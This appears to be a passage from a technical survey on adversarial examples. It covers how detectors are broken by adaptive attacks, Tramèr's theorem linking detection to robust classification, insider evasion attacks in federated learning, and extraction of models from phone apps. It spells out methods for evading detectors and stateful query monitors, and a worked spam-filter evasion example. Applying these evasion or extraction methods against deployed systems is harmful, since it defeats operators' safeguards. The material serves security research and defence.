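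She can avoid this by removing the part of the second direction that works against the first, which here leaves (−6, 18). To a first approximation, a small step in this new direction doesn't change the classifier's error, because 3 × (−6) + 1 × 18 = 0, but it makes the detector less likely to flag the input. She can then alternate between the two goals, taking steps that advance one without harming the other.

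The dropout detector is a real case of a defence that looked stronger than it was because an attack failed. It runs the network 30 times and measures how much the answers vary. If the network says "7" with full confidence on 12 runs and "2" on the other 18, the measure is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48, far above the alarm threshold of 0.02. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it using their merged score, the detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's measure, which uses probabilities. These can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c worked throughout.

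Carlini and Wagner's second attempt ignored the measure. They drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one change that fooled all of them. An example that fools enough versions will probably fool the next one too, and the detector doesn't flag an example when the versions agree. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. It increased the distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, but people still couldn't see it. Carlini and Wagner regarded dropout as the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

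Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues extended this work in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and papers on detection now commonly include an attack aimed at the detector itself. But such an adaptive attack can be weak, and even the standard tests of ordinary classifiers can be improved. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks from a large pool and compared the result with AutoAttack, the usual package of four attacks. Under the Euclidean norm, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, with fewer queries. Designers of detectors also can't be sure their test attacks are strong enough, and they have to write much of the attack themselves.

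### Three detectors from 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack repeatedly searches for pictures that fool the classifier and confuse the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give these pictures their true labels. In use, the suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 10 per cent, the score is 0.9. The alarm threshold for each class is set so that 95 per cent of clean pictures score below it.

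An attack targeted the classifier and verifier jointly, with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The verifier missed 57 per cent of the successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, 57 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 51 per cent on STL-10, which contains everyday objects, as CIFAR-10 does. Four older kinds of detector, each facing an attack on its own score, missed between 97 and 100 per cent. The verifier is a clear advance, but it still missed more than half of the successful examples from an attacker who knew about it.

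The result also depends heavily on the kind of change. When the attack used the Euclidean norm, with a limit of 3.0, about 95 per cent of the examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN got past the verifier. The verifier had trained only on changes limited in the maximum norm, yet on STL-10 it did better against the Euclidean attack than against the others. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also report very similar results for three attacks in the maximum norm, but this is weaker support than it seems, because one of the three starts with examples from AutoAttack and refines them with 80 steps of much the same PGD used in the first.

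In the paper's comparison, the verifier depended more on adversarial training than on the "signatures" credited in the title. Signatures record which activations distinguish genuine members of a class from impostors, and they make the training examples harder to tell from genuine ones. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, 57 per cent of adversarial examples got past the verifier with signatures and 51 per cent without them, though the verifier without signatures was less accurate on clean pictures. Without the adversarial part of the training, almost all the examples got through. The verifier therefore looks a lot like a second classifier with adversarial training, which fits a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

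A detector that reads a network's inner layers stops working when the owner replaces the network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to adapt an existing detector to the new network. The method summarises four stages of the network as four points, trains the detector on how these points relate to one another, and then trains a small correction so that the new network's points resemble the old one's. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across three data sets and four attacks aimed at both the network and the detector, the adapted detector averaged 0.877, against 0.840 for a detector trained afresh on the new network. With the alarm threshold fixed in advance, the adapted detector classified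 70.8 per cent of inputs correctly.

Those attacks may have been too weak. The simplest, FGSM, takes one step, and the strongest takes 100. The 100-step attack should be harder to detect, but the detector scored 0.912 against it and only 0.836 against FGSM. All four attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Perhaps the longer attacks used their extra steps to increase the classifier's error after it was already wrong, which gained nothing. An attacker free to adjust this weighting, λ, could have used those steps to evade the detector. Until someone tests this, 0.877 is best treated as an upper estimate.

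Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, ask an easier question, whether a batch of inputs as a whole looks clean. Carlini and Wagner had found such a comparison useless on raw pictures. *USAD* compares activations near the end of the network instead, and uses two statistics. The first is spread:

V = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of inputs in the batch)

If pairs of clean pictures have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the new batch have 0.8, V is 0.4 for the clean set and 0.2 for the batch. The statistic is the squared difference, 0.04. For the second statistic, the program adds random noise to each picture several times and records how the resulting activations change, since noise should affect an input near a border between classes differently.

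To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the program mixes the batch with the clean reference pictures, splits them at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95 per cent of the random ones. If a batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference pictures, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. Few detectors offer such a guarantee. But a harmless change of source, such as a new camera, can also set off the alarm.

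Against ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, *USAD* detected every batch of ten adversarial pictures. Zhou and colleagues then modified PGD to reduce both statistics while fooling the classifier. Detection fell to 82 per cent for batches of ten but was 99.8 per cent for batches of twenty. Each statistic alone did far worse than the two together when an attack targeted it. For batches of ten, detection fell from 100 to 19 per cent using spread and from 49 to 39 per cent using the noise test. Reducing both statistics at once may be inherently hard, or the attack may have optimised the more complicated objective poorly, as the first attack on dropout did.

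An attacker can evade a batch test more simply by hiding adversarial pictures among other people's inputs. In batches of 50 with ten adversarial pictures, *USAD* raised the alarm only 35 per cent of the time, even though the pictures were made with ordinary PGD and not designed to evade detection. The spread statistic alone raised it 78 per cent of the time, so combining the two lowered the detection rate here. An alarm also doesn't show which of the 50 pictures to distrust.

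### Looking for a series of similar queries

The earliest stateful detector only compared queries from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by opening several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares every query with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, cuts the image into overlapping windows and computes a hash of each window, which is a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes. If too many codes match those of an earlier query, Blacklight raises an alarm.

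Hashing makes the search fast, but attackers can exploit it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, changed one pixel in every window by a full rounding step. If the steps are 50 levels wide, a pixel of 120 belongs to the step from 100 to 149, and adding 50 moves it to the next one. This gives the window a new code even though its other pixels are unchanged. They added this to an existing query attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. An earlier bypass, OARS, is slower but more general. It probes the detector to learn how much random noise makes two queries count as different, and adds that much to every query.

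A stricter similarity test would catch more of these queries, but it would also flag a security camera that sends nearly identical frames all day. Lee and colleagues address this in two phases. The first groups similar queries using coarser rounding, with some secret randomness so that an attacker can't work out where the rounding steps begin. The second tracks the model's confidence across each group. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so confidence in the original label tends to drift, whereas on a static scene it should vary at random. A standard statistical test for correlation over time distinguishes the two once a group has at least 15 queries.

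One comparison tested Blacklight and the new system on 100 attack sequences of 50 queries each and 300 harmless sequences. Both systems flagged every attack. The harmless sequences consisted of unrelated pictures, copies of one picture with random noise, or successive camera frames. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 96 of the 100 camera sequences and 76 of the noisy ones, while the new system flagged none of the 300. When Blacklight was tuned to avoid these false alarms, it flagged none of the harmless sequences but only 41 of the attacks.

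A second experiment hid attack queries in a long stream of ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.91 and 0.42 for Blacklight. It is unclear what these rates measure, because the paper first defines the true-positive rate as the share of malicious queries that the system flags, and later as the share of flagged queries that are malicious. The first meaning is more likely, since under the later definitions the two rates would add up to 1, and they don't.

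There is less evidence that the detector works against adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues tested it against OARS, using two query attacks on 20 pictures from each data set, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, the two OARS attacks succeeded on 35 and 55 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and on none from CIFAR-10. But the test of the new detector covered only its first phase. An attacker who knew about the second phase could try to disguise the drift in confidence, perhaps by putting decoy queries between the real ones. The second phase might also raise false alarms, because a camera filming an approaching car could produce a steady drift without any attack.

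### How many alarms are real?

Even a good detector can be of little use if attacks are rare, because most of its alarms will be false. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector flags 95 per cent of adversarial inputs and 5 per cent of clean ones. It will flag 95 adversarial inputs and 49,995 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 527 will be real.

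There are so many false alarms mainly because there are so many clean inputs. Catching the last five attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but reducing the false-alarm rate would. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean input in 10,500. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers report what share of attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, far stricter than the 5 per cent common in these papers. At 1 per cent, the verifier in *Learning to Verify* caught 21.5 per cent of adaptive PGD examples on CIFAR-10. In the same service, that would mean about 22 real alarms among some 10,000, or one in 466. The operator would have far fewer alarms to deal with but would miss about 78 of the 100 attacks.

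Typical experiments are too small to show whether a detector meets the stricter standard. *Learning to Verify* used 2,000 clean pictures to measure false alarms. Even if a detector raised none on a set that size, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 in a million inputs.

Testing in batches doesn't avoid the problem. A million inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, and at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate the detector would flag about 1,000 clean batches, again leaving around 50,000 inputs to check. If an attacker sent 100 adversarial examples together, they would fill two batches, and *USAD* would almost certainly catch both. If she scattered them, hardly any batch would contain more than one, and the detector would flag those batches only slightly more often than clean ones.

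An operator can still use a detector with many false alarms if checking the flagged inputs takes little work. In the first example, a flagged input is 19 times as likely to be adversarial as one chosen at random, so the operator might run the flagged 5 per cent through a slower and more robust model. Checking 50,000 inputs by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 139 hours. The 95 per cent detection rate in that example is for an attacker who hasn't studied the detector. If the attacker has studied it, the detector will catch fewer attacks and raise just as many false alarms.

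## Could any detector be reliable in principle?

Many detectors have failed, but that may only mean that nobody has designed a good one yet. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a classifier that resists attacks half as large and needs no detector. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so a detector that seems to work extremely well may be less reliable than it appears.

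### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one program, f, which either returns a label or rejects the input. Take a clean input x with the true label y. The program is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives x itself the label y.
- For every input within distance ε of x, it either returns y or rejects.

Under the first condition, rejecting a clean input is an error, so a program that rejects everything fails. A classifier without a detector cannot reject, so it is robust on x only if it gives the label y to every input within the distance.

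The theorem compares the robust risk of the two programs, which is the share of clean inputs on which a program is not robust. From any f with a detector, one can build a classifier g without one such that:

risk of g at distance ε/2 ≤ risk of f at distance ε

On clean inputs, g is also at least as accurate as f. It handles an input z, which an attacker may have altered, as follows.

1. It runs f on z. If f returns a label, g returns the same label.
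2. If f rejects z, g searches all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, g guesses.

To see why this works, suppose f is robust on x at distance ε and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If f accepts z, its label is right, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search must find an accepted input within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different one first, but that input is also within ε of x, since it and x are each within ε/2 of z. f gives the label y to every input it accepts within ε of x, so g returns y in every case.

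For example, suppose pictures are points on a line, with a clean picture of a cat at 0, and let ε be 4. The program answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 5 upwards, and rejects everything else. If the attacker moves the picture to 2, the program rejects it. The search then covers 0 to 4, where the program accepts only the points from 0 to 1, so the new classifier answers "cat". If the attacker moves the picture to 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and may return either "cat" or "dog". The original program still rejects 3, so it detects an attack that the new classifier can get wrong. This is why the guarantee for the classifier extends only half as far.

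Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct about half as many, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by accepting an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. This detector cannot accept a misclassified input z within ε of a clean input x. If it did, the classifier would give the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z, including the point halfway between x and z. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right.

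Such a detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a classifier labels points on the line "cat" up to 2 and "dog" beyond it, and ε is again 4. The classifier correctly labels a clean cat picture at 0.5, but the detector rejects the picture because points just above 2 are less than 2 away and are labeled "dog". The detector's clean accuracy is therefore only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

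The theorem also turns some known limits on classifiers into limits on detectors. For certain artificial tasks, other researchers have proved that a classifier with high clean accuracy cannot also be robust at a distance ε, however much computing it uses. A detector with the same clean accuracy then cannot be robust at 2ε, since it would yield the impossible classifier. (Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, apparently by mistake.)

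### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy in his sense, so he calculated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (missed attacks + false alarms + errors on clean inputs)

Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19 per cent of attacks with a Euclidean budget of 4, with 20 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent errors on clean pictures. These rates add up to at most 44 per cent, so by the theorem one could turn the detector into a classifier with at least 56 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10 per cent at that budget.

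Tramèr found that 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Sometimes the difference was small, such as 7 per cent against 5, but in several cases it was over 40 percentage points. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their detectors were weaker than they believed. Tramèr thought the second more likely, since many of the detectors used simple statistical tests and other researchers had already broken several of them.

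The 12 papers did not necessarily make false statements. Most had tested their detectors only on a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr took those results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack. A designer who reported only that a detector caught FGSM examples may not have meant to claim more. But Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks, and their results on MNIST were even less plausible. The attack budget was 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 1 with a real image of a 7, which no detector can identify as an altered 1.

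The same check gives no reason to doubt the verifier in *Learning to Verify*. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report about 7 per cent errors on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 5.6 per cent false alarms and 57 per cent missed attacks at 8/255. These figures give a bound of about 30 per cent on the robust accuracy of the implied classifier at 4/255, well below the 79 per cent that classifiers had already reached at that budget in 2021.

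### How good are the best classifiers now?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted test has found. In April 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. The model of Mądry and colleagues, the starting point for most of this work, had a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent and a clean accuracy of 87.14 per cent. All these models were trained centrally, with the whole data set in one place.

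Even these scores can fall when someone finds a better attack. The second-placed model scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, higher than the leader's score, but only 73.10 per cent against an attack adapted to its design. Another model's score fell in the same way, from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent.

Robustness also reduces clean accuracy, by more than the RobustBench leaderboard suggests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with the best undefended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended classifier labels 99.5 per cent of clean pictures correctly, almost six percentage points more than the top RobustBench model. The 98 robust models in this category average 87.5 per cent clean accuracy and 53.4 per cent robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, 30 robust models average 73.1 and 46.7 per cent.

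Five years of progress have not made the suspicious detection claims more believable. Three of the detectors that Tramèr checked implied classifiers that would have set robustness records on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm. One implied 81 per cent robust accuracy at 10/255 and another 80 per cent at 13/255. Robust accuracy cannot fall as the perturbation budget shrinks, so both classifiers would score at least 80 per cent at 8/255, well above the current record. The third detector implied 96 per cent at 2/255, but no model on the leaderboard classifies 96 per cent of clean images correctly.

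A defender with limited resources might do better to make the classifier itself robust than to add a detector. The verifier's robust accuracy with detection is roughly 30 to 42 per cent at 8/255, depending on how far its different kinds of error overlap. One adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench, a ResNet-18 like the verifier, reaches 52.48 per cent at that budget without rejecting any inputs. However, its clean accuracy is 85.71 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for the classifier the verifier protects. The attacks were also different, so the comparison is rough.

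### Does computing time matter?

The classifier in Tramèr's proof would be far too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each, so the classifier might have to search 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, pictures. A program could instead use gradients to look for a picture the detector accepts, but it might miss one. Tramèr considers an efficient version of this construction implausible. An efficient detector might therefore exist even if no efficient classifier is equally robust at half the distance.

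He replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, but this doesn't carry over to new pictures. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robustness requires more data no matter how much computing power is available. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so even a slow classifier with record robustness would be a surprise.

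Later results on RobustBench weaken this argument somewhat. Three networks of increasing size, each trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached 58.50, 63.38 and 66.10 per cent. The current leader used 300 million such images. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, because an image generator produces them, so designers seem to have gained robustness partly by using more computation. But they used it during training, whereas the classifier in the proof uses it on each new input. The leaderboard can't show how much computation on each input would help, because RobustBench excludes defences that run an optimisation loop on each input, according to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation.

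Certified defences have mathematically proven robustness, so comparing them doesn't depend on how strong anyone's attacks are. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector that runs efficiently. The classifier had 39 per cent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33 per cent at 8/255. The detector had 37 per cent at 8/255 and 32 per cent at 16/255. Detection was easier by almost exactly the factor of two in the theorem. This is only one pair of methods, and Tramèr warns that certified results are weaker evidence here, because with unlimited computing any robust classifier could be certified by checking every nearby input.

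### Detectors outside the theorem

Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every error within the budget, including errors that no attacker could find. Suppose a camera signs each picture with a secret key, and a program rejects any picture that doesn't match its signature. Signature schemes commonly reduce a file to a 256-bit code, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Among 10²⁹³¹ nearby pictures, a vast number will match the original signature by coincidence, and some of them would probably fool the classifier. The program would then not be robust by Tramèr's definition, even though nobody knows a practical way to find such a picture. In practice, the program would be reliable, but only against changes made after the camera signed the file, so it would accept a genuine photograph of a road sign with an adversarial sticker on it.

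The theorem also covers only programs that judge one input at a time, which excludes stateful detectors and batch tests. Neither provides the accept-or-reject decision for each point near a single input that the construction requires.

For detectors that judge single inputs, the theorem applies to one measure of distance at a time. A detector that is robust in the maximum norm yields a classifier that is robust in that norm, and perhaps in no other. For example, Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy was 66.7 per cent at 8/255 in the maximum norm. When they instead limited the sum of all the changes to 12, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, its robust accuracy fell to 7.8 per cent.

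Some attacks have no suitable measure of distance. The proof adds two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε, but this fails for stickers and patches if distance is the area of the single block that contains every altered pixel. For example, one patch of 25 pixels might be in the top left corner of a 28-by-28 picture and another in the bottom right. Each patch fits in a block of 25 pixels, but a single block that covers both must include all 784 pixels of the picture. Tramèr left open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

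The theorem also does not rule out a detector that catches careless attackers, such as someone who runs downloaded attack code without checking whether the victim uses a detector. Such a detector can make many errors within the budget and still be useful, provided those attackers rarely find them. Its designer still needs to test it on strong attacks, as Carlini and Wagner showed.

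## What does an attacker gain by joining a federation?

An attacker who knows the victim's model can search for inputs that fool both the model and its detector. Joining a federation may be an easy way to get that knowledge, since FedAvg sends every parameter of the current model to each client the server selects. Avent and colleagues therefore consider black-box access less relevant to federated learning, though it is a natural assumption for a model in a data centre. How much the attacker gains depends on which version of the model she receives and whether she could have obtained it without joining.

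### Which version does a client get?

A phone that takes part only once usually gives its owner white-box access to a version of the model that the server has since changed. An attacker can get a more recent version by controlling more phones. Suppose a federation has 10 million phones and the server picks 1,000 at random for each of 2,000 rounds. A single phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked in any round and about an 18 per cent chance of taking part at least once. If the attacker controls 100 phones, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them takes part in the last 100 rounds, when the model should be close to its final form.

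Even a copy from the last round may differ from the model people use, because operators often train several variants and choose between them afterwards. They may also send the candidates to phones that took no part in the training, to test them on those phones' data. A phone can therefore receive the final model without having helped train it, or help train a model that nobody uses. Some federations are simpler. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) describes a process in which every client receives a copy of the final model once training ends.

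### What could she have got without joining?

An attacker may gain little by joining a federation because, as Avent and colleagues point out, operators usually launch a federated model in the same way as a centrally trained one. A typical launch includes manual checks, a trial on some devices alongside the old model and a gradual release to the rest. If a company trains a keyboard model centrally and installs it on a billion phones, anyone who owns one of those phones has a copy without joining a federation.

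A fair comparison is therefore between federated and central models that run in the same place. If the finished model runs on everybody's phone, joining the federation only gives the attacker an early version of a model she will soon have anyway. She gains much more by joining if the model runs on a server. Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a model to read scans and let other clinics use it over the internet for a fee. A clinic can only send scans and read the answers, but a dishonest employee at one of the ten hospitals can copy the parameters. If the hospitals had sent their scans to one company for training, only that company's staff could have copied the parameters.

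Federated training might also make the model easier or harder to fool. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) tested this by training a federated and a central ResNet-50 until both had about the same clean accuracy, then attacking each with white-box PGD. On ImageNet200, with a budget of 2/255 in the maximum norm, the federated model had a robust accuracy of 13.4 per cent and the central model 3.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, both were below 0.1 per cent. The federated model did slightly better, but an attacker with a copy of either model could fool it nearly every time on CIFAR-10 and most of the time on ImageNet200.

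### How a member could get spam past the others' filters

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) studies evasion attacks by one client on another. One of its examples is a spam filter that email users train together. A very simple filter might give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message and block the message if the total is above zero. A spammer could attack it as follows.

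1. She joins with an ordinary email account, trains the filter honestly on her own mail and uploads the result.
2. She keeps a copy of the finished filter.
3. She writes an advertisement and runs it through her copy. It scores 2.9, so the other members' filters would block it.
4. She replaces "winner" (1.5) with "recipient" (0.2) and "prize" (1.1) with "refund" (0.3), which lowers the score to 0.8. Adding "meeting" (−0.6) and "regards" (−0.5) brings it down to −0.3.
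5. She sends the message to the other members. Under FedAvg their filters are identical to hers, so all of them let it through.

If the filter is a neural network, a word has no fixed weight. The attacker can still use the gradient to estimate which changes would help, then run the changed message through her copy of the filter again to check.

The operator has almost no chance of noticing the preparation. Screening clients' updates doesn't help, because the attacker's update was honest, and she tested all her drafts on her own computer. Other people receive only the finished message, which their filters classify as legitimate. They can report it as spam and the filter can learn from their reports, but if the attacker is still a member, she can repeat the search on the next version of the filter.

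### What membership added in experiments

Kim and colleagues measured these attacks on CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News, each divided among 40 simulated clients with non-IID data. The CelebA task was to classify photographs of celebrities by whether the person was smiling, was male, wore glasses and wore a hat, which gives 16 possible combinations. The Fake News task was to classify articles as real or fake. Every client attacked every other client using PGD with ten steps and a Euclidean budget of 4.5.

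They compared three ways of training. Under FedAvg, all clients have the same model, so an insider has white-box access to her victim's. Under local training, each client learns only from its own data and shares nothing, so an insider can only make adversarial examples on her own model and hope they fool the victim's. The third method, FedEM, is a form of personalised federated learning, which gives each client a somewhat different model. The clients jointly train three models, and each client combines the models' predictions in its own proportions, such as 70, 20 and 10 per cent. An insider's mixture is similar but not identical to her victim's, so she has grey-box access.

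An outsider had none of these models and used a substitute model to attack. The table gives average accuracies, where 1 means the model was always right.

| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against insiders | Robust accuracy against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
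| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Under FedAvg, insiders' attacks always succeeded. Joining the federation helped an attacker very little on CIFAR-10, where outsiders' attacks already reduced the model's accuracy to 0.02. It helped more on CelebA, where 13 per cent of outsiders' attacks failed, and most on Fake News, where 25 per cent failed.

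These outsiders were probably much better equipped than real ones. Their substitute model was also trained by FedAvg, and the only difference from the victim's model that Kim and colleagues mention is the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The outsiders therefore seem to have had the equivalent of all 40 clients' data. A real outsider would have to find similar data and train a model on them, while an insider receives the victim's model as part of federated learning. The experiment may understate the value of membership for this reason, even on CIFAR-10.

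### Why do local models look robust?

On CIFAR-10, the local models had a robust accuracy of 0.33 against insiders, compared with 0.00 for FedAvg. This may overstate how well local training protects the clients, because the local models' clean accuracy was only 0.38, and a poor model can look robust when it has little accuracy to lose. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a truck is right about 10 per cent of the time, and no attack can lower that accuracy.

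Kim and colleagues also measured the two accuracies on different pictures, using the victim's own data for clean accuracy and the attacker's data for accuracy under attack. Because the data were non-IID, a local model would probably do worse on another client's pictures even without an attack. The fall from 0.38 to 0.33 therefore doesn't show how much damage the attack did, if any.

Poor accuracy cannot fully explain the local models' robustness, though. On Fake News, they were both more robust than FedAvg's models and more accurate on clean articles (0.79 against 0.61). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, the local models were inaccurate but still vulnerable, with a clean accuracy of 0.29 and a robust accuracy against insiders of only 0.04.

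Differences between the clients' models also affect whether an attack transfers. Kim and colleagues measured these differences with the inter-boundary distance. They moved an input in a fixed direction, recorded how far it went before each of two models changed its label, and took the difference. In the direction of an attack on CIFAR-10, this distance averaged 0 between FedAvg clients, 4.5 between FedEM clients and 24 between clients with locally trained models. When the distance is large, an adversarial example that just crosses the attacker's own boundary may fall well short of the victim's.

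FedEM seems to offer a good compromise, with a clean accuracy of 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.13 against insiders, but the second figure is best read as an upper estimate because the insider in this test attacked only her own mixture. She receives all three shared models and lacks only the proportions in which her victim combines them. Since these add up to 1, only two numbers are unknown. She could look for a change that fools many different mixtures, as Carlini and Wagner did for many versions of a network with dropout. When Kim and colleagues tried something similar, averaging the changes computed by several malicious clients with different mixtures, more of the attacks on FedEM succeeded. They went on to combine FedEM with adversarial training in a defence called pFedDef.

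### Would anyone notice these changes?

The experiments show that insiders can fool the model, but not that people would miss the changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a Euclidean budget of 4.5 allows a typical change of 4.5/√3,072, or 0.08, to each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 21 levels out of 255. Most people in the bird survey noticed changes of 8 levels. But researchers often rescale pixel values before training, and then the same budget could mean a change several times smaller.

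The Fake News attack is even less realistic. A language model, BERT, first turned each article into a list of numbers, which the classifier took as input. PGD changed those numbers rather than the article's text. A real attacker would have to find a readable article that produces the altered numbers, and there may not be one.

### Can a client open her copy?

An insider has white-box access only if she can read the model on her device, and Li and colleagues doubt that she can. To help train Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, a user has to install an app. According to Li and colleagues, such apps encrypt the model or seal it inside the software, and encrypt their communication with the server. To read the model, a user would have to hack the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic, which they consider impractical. Their attacker therefore trains a substitute model using only the data of the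 clients she controls.

This objection is weaker for hospitals and companies, which often run the training on their own computers. Their technicians may be able to copy the parameters like any other file. For phones, the best evidence comes from attempts to extract models from ordinary apps.

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes two main methods of extracting a model from an app. In static analysis, the attacker unpacks the app and searches it for model files, which often have recognisable endings such as .tflite. If the file is encrypted, the attacker can use dynamic analysis, running the app and copying the model from memory after the app has decrypted it. Huang and colleagues consider this practical on a phone the attacker controls, and a malicious client controls its own phone. But they say extraction is far from trivial, because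 some developers use their own encryption or unusual software.

Large surveys of apps confirm both points. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study, also called *SoK*, in which Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models from the app's files worked for 49 per cent of them. Methods that read memory or measure side effects of the computation, such as its timing, succeeded in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. In a smaller set of 1,511 popular apps, an automated tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250, or 83 per cent.

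A federated client downloads a new model for training, so the model may never be among the app's files. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component, found SafetyCore's model by static analysis, but explains that encrypting the model or downloading it straight into memory would not have been enough to protect it. An attacker with full control of the phone can intercept the function that loads the model and copy the model at that moment. This function is fairly easy to find because most of the software that runs such models is open source.

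Earlier figures suggest that developers have long struggled with this problem. Sun, Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), found that 41 per cent of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them at all, as *NeuroDeX* (2025) recounts. About two thirds of the apps they analysed that did protect their models still leaked them. If those apps were typical, roughly 80 per cent of all apps with models had models that could be extracted (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66). Many of the models were used for security tasks, such as recognising faces or detecting malware. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large companies, and two of the five that replied already knew what a leak could do but had no good solution.

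Extracting the file may not be enough, because many phone models can make predictions but cannot compute gradients. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) describes a tool that converts such a model back into an ordinary network. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it converted 92.6 per cent of 244 models from real apps. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for black-box attacks. This gap is far larger than the one Kim and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the outside attackers in that study had such a good substitute model. A federated client may not need the tool, because her phone must already compute gradients to train the model.

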